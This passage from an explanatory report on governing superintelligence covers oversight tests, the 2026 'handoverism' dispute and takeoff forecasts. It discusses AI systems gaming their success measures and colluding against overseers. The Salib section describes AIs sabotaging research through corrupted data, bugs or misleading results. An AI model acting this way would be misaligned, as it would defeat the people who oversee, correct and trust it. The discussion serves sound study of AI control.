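People using the method can agree on each goal and still disagree on policy. With superintelligence, both speed and safety deserve more weight, so a proposal to delay it by five years does better on safety and worse on speed. Whether someone should support the delay still depends on how much weight they gave each goal to begin with. Global surveillance has the same problem, since it might prevent a catastrophe but would also concentrate power. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later work, and their list of goals is better suited to checking a plan for omissions than to choosing between plans.

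### How much of this needs superintelligence?

Bostrom and colleagues don't separate the problems that would arise only with superintelligence from those that human-level AI would bring anyway. The two are hard to separate in their scenario, which begins with cheap, generally intelligent machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. A machine can do that without being superintelligent, if it is about as good as the people it replaces and costs less. The table shows one way to divide their list.

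| Group | Human-level AI could already bring | Probably needs superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Racing between developers; disruption of existing institutions | Rapid discovery of weapons far beyond present science |
| Allocation | Income moving from workers to owners; automated surveillance; very fast growth | One developer gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world |
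| Population | Mistreatment of digital minds; elections swamped by copies | Nothing clearly new |
| Process | Officials who don't understand the technology; events that outrun legislation | Persuasion that almost nobody can resist; human opinions that add no information |

Most of the list falls in the middle column. Even the abundance in the income example may belong there, because Hanson's estimate is for machines at human level. This weakens the claim that superintelligence is a separate problem for governance. A government that waited for superintelligence before dealing with racing or the replacement of workers would be acting late.

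Bostrom and colleagues could reply that they claim only a difference of degree. They say, for instance, that extreme concentration of wealth is more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times. But a difference of degree mostly supports stronger versions of familiar measures, such as higher taxes on capital and stricter safety tests, and doesn't by itself show a need for a new kind of institution.

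The right-hand column supports that better. In most of its entries, people lose the ability either to judge what a system is doing or to refuse it, and nearly every existing method of control relies on one of those abilities.

### Can people hold a system to account if they can't follow it?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds and can therefore understand each other, and that political philosophers have never had to state this assumption because it has always been true. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for it. Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree if anyone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. Citizens can't check a power unless they can tell when it is being used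 arbitrarily. Under Joseph Raz's less demanding standard, an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They needn't follow its reasoning, but they do need to be able to judge its record.

Rost tests the assumption by imagining a superintelligence with a limited job in government, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or abolish the system's role, and they must renew it at regular intervals. Rost also assumes the system is at least trying to do its job, so the problems that follow aren't just consequences of failed alignment.

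Rost then applies six tests, trying each one first on an existing institution.

| Test | Question | Existing example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | An algorithm that advises American judges on sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, make it explain itself and penalise it? | Central banks | Unsolved, but technical progress might solve it |
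| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Dictators in the Roman Republic, who served for at most six months | Unsolved, but technical progress might solve it |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' right to object to proposed EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
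| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it fails? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and would remain regardless of how the system was built. The superintelligence passes none of the six tests, and it fails four of them structurally. Nobody yet knows how to make a system accept correction when it can resist, but a technical solution may exist, so Rost doesn't count this problem as structural.

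Subsidiarity fails because the system's job would tend to grow. Legislators who saw it doing well might democratically vote to give it more work. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Its task would also have no sharp boundary, since a weapons treaty also affects trade, energy and policing. Rost suggests a separate remedy for each kind of growth: firm constitutional limits, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the boundary. Resilience fails because a government that relied on one system would be in trouble if that system broke down. Several systems that check each other would help. These problems are hard, but political scientists have long worked on similar ones.

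The failure of legitimacy is harder to repair. Rost distinguishes between systems whose reasoning is hidden and systems whose reasoning people couldn't follow even with full access to it. The sentencing algorithm, COMPAS, was of the first kind, a simple statistical model that its developer kept as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it as long as they received warnings about its limits. Better tools for examining the inside of AI models might reveal hidden reasoning, but they wouldn't help if a decision depended on mental steps that no human can take. Rost expects a superintelligence to make many such decisions, because those steps would be the source of its advantage.

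Non-domination fails for a related reason. When a human institution has too much power, reformers can narrow its mandate or replace its officials. But reorganisation cannot remove power that comes from a permanent gap in ability. A legal right to overrule the system does little if nobody can use it in practice. Rost thinks philosophers would have to rethink what it means to contest the decisions of something so much more capable than humans.

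Central banks show the kind of oversight people would lose with superintelligence. Most citizens can't follow monetary policy, and elected politicians deliberately leave it to experts. But anyone can see whether inflation is near its target. The bank publishes minutes, its governor must answer legislators' questions, and politicians can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. These checks work separately, so if the minutes are unhelpful, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are evasive, they can still look at the inflation figures.

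Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligence would fail together because they all require overseers who can judge its performance for themselves. People might see that a crisis had ended but be unable to tell whether the system had ended it. Its explanations would help only if legislators could evaluate them. The system might also predict how people planned to measure its success, and then influence the measurements. People might even be unable to choose a good measure if the system alone understood how well the measure tracked what they cared about.

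A long run of good results would not be enough to show that a system is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy one waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same results. Rost's partial solution is to use such systems only where people can judge the outcome directly. That would allow many uses, since people can count deaths from a disease without understanding the drug that reduces them. But it would rule out decisions whose results take decades to appear, including many of those governments would most want help with.

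### How strong is Rost's argument?

Rost imagines a superintelligence that governs people, whereas most regulators would be trying to govern an AI that a company had built. The problems overlap because a regulator also has to judge a system's behaviour, and if it can't follow the system's reasoning, it may not know what a good test result means. But the regulator's task is easier in one respect, because it can refuse to approve a system it doesn't understand and needn't justify that system's decisions to the public.

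A more basic objection is that the argument is circular. Rost takes tests from democratic theory, which values public understanding, and applies them to something defined as beyond public understanding. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while the sentencing algorithm partly fails on legitimacy. These results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but they don't answer the objection, which is about superintelligence. Rost's definitions add to the circularity. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to break the forms of oversight that work today, so a radical gap breaks them by definition. The important question is whether superintelligence would create a gap that wide, and philosophy can't answer it.

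The gap may be narrower for several reasons. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as OpenAI's computer-checked Yang-Mills proof illustrates. Superintelligence might also consist of many fast AGIs working together, as in Aguirre's minimal picture. A person with enough time might then be able to follow each step of their work, and inspectors could check a sample, as auditors do with a large company's accounts. Rost accepts that if the reasoning is merely hidden, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem.

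Politics is harder to oversee than mathematics, though. No program can check whether a budget is wise, and checking a sample of decisions can easily miss the one in a million that causes a disaster. People's ability to oversee a superintelligence would probably vary by subject, as AI ability does now. They might oversee it quite well in engineering and hardly at all in diplomacy.

### Could other AI systems help people oversee?

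If people can't keep up alone, they could ask other AI systems for help. Legislators already rely similarly on staff economists to tell them whether a central bank's explanation makes sense, though few legislators could check the economists' models. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the super-persuader. The law might recognise someone's consent only if that person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal.

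Choosing the adviser is difficult. An AI as capable as the system it watches would be about as hard to understand, so people would need an independent reason to trust it. A weaker AI might be easier to trust but would miss more. Rost cites research in which weak supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much supervisors would miss if the gap in ability were very large.

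Using several AI systems with different aims would also help, because people could investigate the points where the systems disagree instead of following every argument, much as a judge listens to experts from both sides. Rost thinks any workable plan would need something like this, because no single system would then hold unchecked power. The approach would fail if the systems cooperated with each other against people, or if they all had the same fault. A shared fault is a considerable danger when developers use similar training methods and data.

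People could also build up trust in stages by testing a modest system thoroughly, using it to help check a slightly stronger one, and so on, so that no overseer is far less capable than the system it checks. This seems the most promising version of the reply, but each stage takes time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes a related proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants AI monitoring to keep humans in control and well-aligned systems to stay ahead of badly aligned ones. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI is getting worse at reading its models' reasoning suggests that the early stages are already difficult.

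AI advisers would help more with accountability than with legitimacy. Citizens who accept a decision because one AI has rated another as reliable haven't assessed the reasons for the decision. People already trust human experts they can't check themselves, but somebody outside the institution can check those experts. A citizen who doubts the central bank can find an economist who disagrees with it, or spend a few years learning economics. There might be no person who could check a superintelligence, and then everyone who wanted to challenge an AI would depend on another AI.

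### The November 2026 dispute over handing over decisions

By the autumn of 2026, people inside AI companies were arguing publicly about whether humans should keep making the important decisions. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies, and he urged them to reject that consensus. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball later turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website, with a note that the views were his own.

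*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) gives an example of this resignation. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI once superintelligence existed, and that he hoped the AI would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he was more afraid that everyone would die. Critics have started to call this view "handoverism".

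The dispute became a quarrel between companies on November 25. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, once it can do so safely. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars. They think it is irrational, and perhaps wrong, to insist on a human driver if the evidence shows that a machine prevents more deaths. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

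Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek, 2026).

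Amodei replied to the Axios article within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. Even if an autocrat could make decisions more efficiently, he argued, that would be no reason to give up self-determination. He objected that the article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the first "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. His view of the second was mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that such automation is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he also thought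 some uses might have to slow or stop, to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its own successors without enough supervision.

He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his own earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, he had said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. In 2024, he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order humans around. The second remark is less alarming in context because, as Mills explains, Amodei was talking about research groups, in which an AI might replace the professor who directs the graduate students. Amodei has also said that in many cases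 people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mowshowitz, who has criticized him on other matters, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record.

Williams (2026) is less convinced, arguing in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Both judgements may be right, since a chief executive can reject an idea that many of his colleagues accept.

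Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sound for any single task but weakens as tasks accumulate. Suppose one AI designs a drug, another runs the trial and a third advises the regulator on whether to approve it. Each has only completed a task, and a human official still signs the form. But if the official can't evaluate the advice and always follows it, the AI systems are making the decision. This is the first of Rost's routes by which a limited mandate grows, and it can happen without anyone choosing to hand over control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, worries about a version of this in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is going on.

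The same difficulty applies to the companies that criticised Anthropic. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, and according to Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Both companies oppose giving AI control of society, but they are giving it more and more of the work that shapes the next AI systems.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and the company. Part of the reasoning is close to Rost's. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never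 build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they asked every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. That is a sensible place to start because Rost's argument suggests that overseers' ability to keep up would fail first. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules. Amodei also accepts that self-improvement may need limits but hasn't said where they should be.

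Mowshowitz thinks these gaps show that no laboratory has a real alternative to a handover. He believes that not building superintelligence is the only stable way to avoid a handover, and that every other plan would collapse or lead to something worse. This may be too strong, because overseeing AI in stages could work if development were slow enough. But nobody has shown that it works across a large gap in ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still building stronger systems without an agreed limit on how fast they do so.

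## How much time might separate AGI from superintelligence?

If superintelligence followed AGI within months, governments wouldn't have time to write a second set of rules, so the rules governing AGI would already have to be fit for superintelligence. If the gap lasted decades, governments could regulate AGI first and revise the rules as they learned which ones failed. If it lasted a few years, an existing agency might have time to tighten its rules, but a country without such an agency might not have time to set one up.

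Takeoff usually means the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, but some forecasts use the word for an earlier period. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy applies it mainly to the time between AI that already has a huge impact and AI that can do every cognitive task. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of AI research to being able to automate all of it. He put the chance of this taking less than a year at about 10%, less than three years at 30% and less than ten years at 70%. Those odds cover the approach to AGI, not the time a government would have afterwards.

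### How AI research could speed itself up

A fast takeoff depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks into three steps:

1. A more capable model does more and better research work, as if the company had hired extra researchers.
2. The extra labour raises the company's total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

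Davidson asks whether this loop could accelerate even if the company never got another chip. If so, the years needed to build chip factories and power stations would not slow the loop.

Diminishing returns are the main thing that slows progress. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Whether progress still accelerates depends on how quickly the required work grows. Suppose a company has handed all its AI research to AI systems, has a fixed stock of chips, and takes six months to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, who work through the next problem twice as fast. The table gives three invented cases.

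| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first three doublings | Time to become 64 times as efficient | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5, 3.4 | 20 months | 23 months |
| Twice as much | 6, 6, 6 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 3 times as much | 6, 9, 13.5 | 10 years | 57 years |

In every row, each improvement takes more research than the one before. In the top row, each still arrives sooner than the last because the workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed. Economists model this process using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. It is about 1.7 in the top row, 1 in the middle and 0.6 at the bottom. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) calls the outcome an explosion if *r*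 is above 1 and a fizzle if it is below. A modest error in measuring *r* can therefore change a forecast from two years to several decades. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't produce a date, because nobody knows how many doublings lie between AGI and superintelligence.

Computing power also limits the pace of progress. The example assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, but they also need chips to run experiments. If doubling the workforce raised output only 1.4 times, the doublings in the top row would take 6, 6.4 and 6.9 months, so progress would gradually slow instead of accelerating.

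Experiments also take time, however clever the researcher. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Not every improvement needs a run of that size, but if each doubling of efficiency took at least three months, the company in the top row would need almost three years to become 1,000 times as efficient.

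Estimates of *r* based on past progress may also be too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, one technique improves efficiency 1.1 times at a small scale and 4 times at a much larger one. A company that discovered it, bought many more chips and then measured the gain would credit the algorithm with all of it, though the gain would have stayed small without the extra chips. Davidson thinks the error is minor because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much. He is guessing about companies' internal practices, and has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

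### What the 2026 measurements found

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on the loop's first step. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the agents of researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

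Kahn described the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but OpenAI measured running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but agents can't explain the whole increase because OpenAI also had far more computing power than before.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at tasks with a checkable result. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks, so its overall progress probably won't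 keep pace with these figures.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from newer OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google. Forecasters often track the longest task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Naam found that estimates of this length based on benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap widened between June and October. This is good evidence against forecasts that full automation of research is almost here, but it matters less for what would happen afterward, because AI that had fully automated research would by definition have closed the gap.

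The effect on the whole loop is harder to measure. The best attempt came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

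Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

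Anthropic's speedup may instead have come from a training method that OpenAI adopted a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had already doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. A company can make that gain only once, so progress would then stay fast but steady, whereas a feedback loop would keep speeding it up. The next year or two should help to show which explanation is right.

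Davidson takes METR's findings at face value. They have made him more confident that a loop exists and persuaded him that better models add much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about computing power, because a doubling of pace doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace. He thinks the question of an explosion "could still go either way", but even without one he expects automated research to make progress much faster than it is now.

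In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold gives less warning if a company and its reviewers can disagree about whether a model has passed it.

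### Has progress become seven times faster?

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki wanted developers to have a common measure on which to base safety limits.

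In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. The measure exaggerates the change since 2026 because it missed much of the progress before then, which left the earlier line unusually flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which have nearly the same loss although almost three years separate them. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly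 equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

The sharp fall might also reflect OpenAI's recovery from a setback. According to gw, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. That would explain a sudden drop without any help from AI, and gw thinks Cotra and her colleagues should have included it among their explanations. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.

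Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On December 5, METR hypothesized that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Anthropic had published its own loss curve the day before. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

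The loss record is good evidence that pretraining is improving again at OpenAI. METR's study of Anthropic is more informative about a feedback loop, because METR tried to separate the effect of AI assistance from other causes. A doubled pace is already a large change for regulators, but it is compatible with every row of the table above.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried hardest to estimate the length of the gap. Its *Takeoff Forecast* divides the gap into steps between milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the top person in the field at AI research, works more quickly, and costs little enough for a company to use many copies at once. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than the best human at that job, and a superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive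 task. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long people would take without AI's help, then how much AI would speed up the work.

The time between AGI and superintelligence depends on how long the research would take people and how much AI would speed it up, and both are hard to estimate. Research that would take people ten years would take six months if AI made it 20 times as fast, but two years if AI made it only five times as fast. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed large speed-ups and put its milestones within months of each other in 2027.

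The group's dates have since moved in both directions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In the group's *AI 2040*, a scenario written to recommend a policy, superintelligence would have come in 2030 if governments had not delayed it. These dates suggest about two years from automated coding to superintelligence, though the first is a median and the second was chosen for a story. The group's stated expectation is much wider, with smarter-than-human AI probably arriving in 1 to 10 years.

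METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's model for relying too heavily on an assumption about whether AI's progress on longer tasks is accelerating. Changing that assumption could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33. Its 2032 date is for the automation of nearly all AI research, which would come before superintelligence.

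Several prominent forecasts from late 2026 are about AGI alone. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Someone could agree with both forecasts and expect superintelligence in 2029 or in 2060, because neither implies anything about the time between AGI and superintelligence.

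The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came closer to forecasting superintelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he used to think it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Matching every expert is nearer to Aguirre's "full" AGI than to superintelligence, but a system that could do it cheaply and in millions of copies might soon go further.

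In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The 20% chance probably matters more for governance than the median, since a government that planned only for 2040 would be unprepared for an explosion before 2029.

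Nobody can have a record of predicting superintelligence yet, and the record on AGI is poor. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and eleven years later changed the date to 2040. In 2020 Cotra, who now works at METR, published a median forecast of 2050. A government can't use forecasts that can move by decades to decide how long a gap to prepare for.

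### Might AI systems refuse to improve themselves?

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would often have good reason not to improve itself. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that such an AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave.

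The argument applies the usual case for AI risk to AI itself. People have reason to fear a more capable AI because its goals might conflict with theirs and they don't know how to align it. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger. Training the successor on the same objective wouldn't be enough, since training can produce goals that differ from the objective. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective might find that casting clips works better and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the original AI would regard it as a failure and a rival.

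Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and aligning the result. Salib thinks they will probably come in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human level, "at least if the AIs have their way". AI systems might cooperate to stop people from building stronger ones.

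Events since 2024 have shown the limits of this prediction. Models that can explain the danger now do much of the work of building their successors, and METR found that progress was speeding up. This doesn't refute Salib, who was writing about systems that pursue lasting goals of their own and who warned that people could push AI past human level themselves. But the use of models to build their successors at OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't depend on the models' goals, because people choose the research and pay for the chips, and agents carry out the tasks. Developers would also have good reason to retrain or replace a model that refused.

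The argument is weakest for improvements that don't change an AI's goals, such as running a model faster or making more copies of it. These leave its training unchanged, and in Aguirre's minimal picture they could be enough for superintelligence. Salib replies that each copy might pursue its own success at the others' expense, and that an AI would have trouble acquiring faster hardware without people noticing. The hardware objection doesn't apply to a company that wants a faster model, since the company could buy the hardware itself.

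Even if Salib is right about some future system, a government couldn't safely count on its reluctance to lengthen the gap. He suggests that such an AI could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce misleading results. This might delay superintelligence, but it would mean that developers had lost control of an AI at about human level. The delay could also end badly, because an AI that learned to align a successor with its own goals would have no further reason to wait.

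### Is AGI the last point at which people can govern superintelligence?

Jerome Glenn, a futurist, argues in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that people must shape superintelligence before it exists. He chaired a panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. Glenn compares today's specialised AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult. Parents decide what a young child wears and eats, but they have only partial control over a teenager and none over an adult, so they must influence the child before it grows up. He wants the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and discuss proposals including a framework convention and a global observatory to give early warnings.

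Part of this conclusion comes from Glenn's definition, which makes superintelligence independent of human control and beyond human understanding. By that definition, nobody could govern a superintelligence after it arrived, regardless of the evidence about AI. On the other definitions, people might still be able to inspect a superintelligence or switch it off, and the chance to govern it wouldn't vanish on a particular day. The analogy is also misleading about time, because adolescence lasts for years and parents know roughly when it will end, while the gap after AGI might last months and begin without anyone agreeing that it had.

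Glenn's practical advice holds up better against these objections than his analogy does. He places the critical period at the transition to AGI, not after it, and says it has already begun. If the gap between AGI and superintelligence is short, this period is the only time people could set up controls. If the gap is long, controls set up now would still apply to the AI systems doing the research, and governments could relax them later. Following the advice would do harm mainly if early rules were both badly designed and hard to change.

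Governments could also try to lengthen the gap, as the two superpowers do in *AI 2040*. OpenAI's experience in August suggests a narrow restriction wouldn't achieve much. After new security rules limited work on its Astra models, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the reduction by moving computing power to other models. A limit meant to slow progress towards superintelligence would have to cover how companies use the chips it frees.

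## Why plan before superintelligence exists?

The gap between AGI and superintelligence could last months or decades, so the case for planning early can't depend on a forecast date. Its proponents rely on five arguments with different premises, so someone who rejects one may still have good reason to accept another.

### Institutions take years to build

Governing superintelligence may require an institution that doesn't exist yet, such as an international inspectorate. The warning time is the period between clear evidence that superintelligence is coming and its arrival. If building the institution takes longer than that, a government that waits for the evidence will be too late. The logic is sound, so the argument depends on how long institutions take to build. Efforts to govern nuclear and autonomous weapons provide some figures.

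| Effort | First step | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | The United States presented it in June 1946 | Dead by early 1947 | No agreement |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 | Began operating in 1957 | Under 4 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1961 | Opened for signature in 1968, in force in 1970 | About 8 years |
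| Rules on autonomous weapons | UN discussions began in 2013 | In November 2026, states agreed to draft rules by 2028 | 13 years so far |

The talks on autonomous weapons were slow partly because they take place under a convention whose 128 member states can each block a deal. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words and left open whether the future rules would be binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

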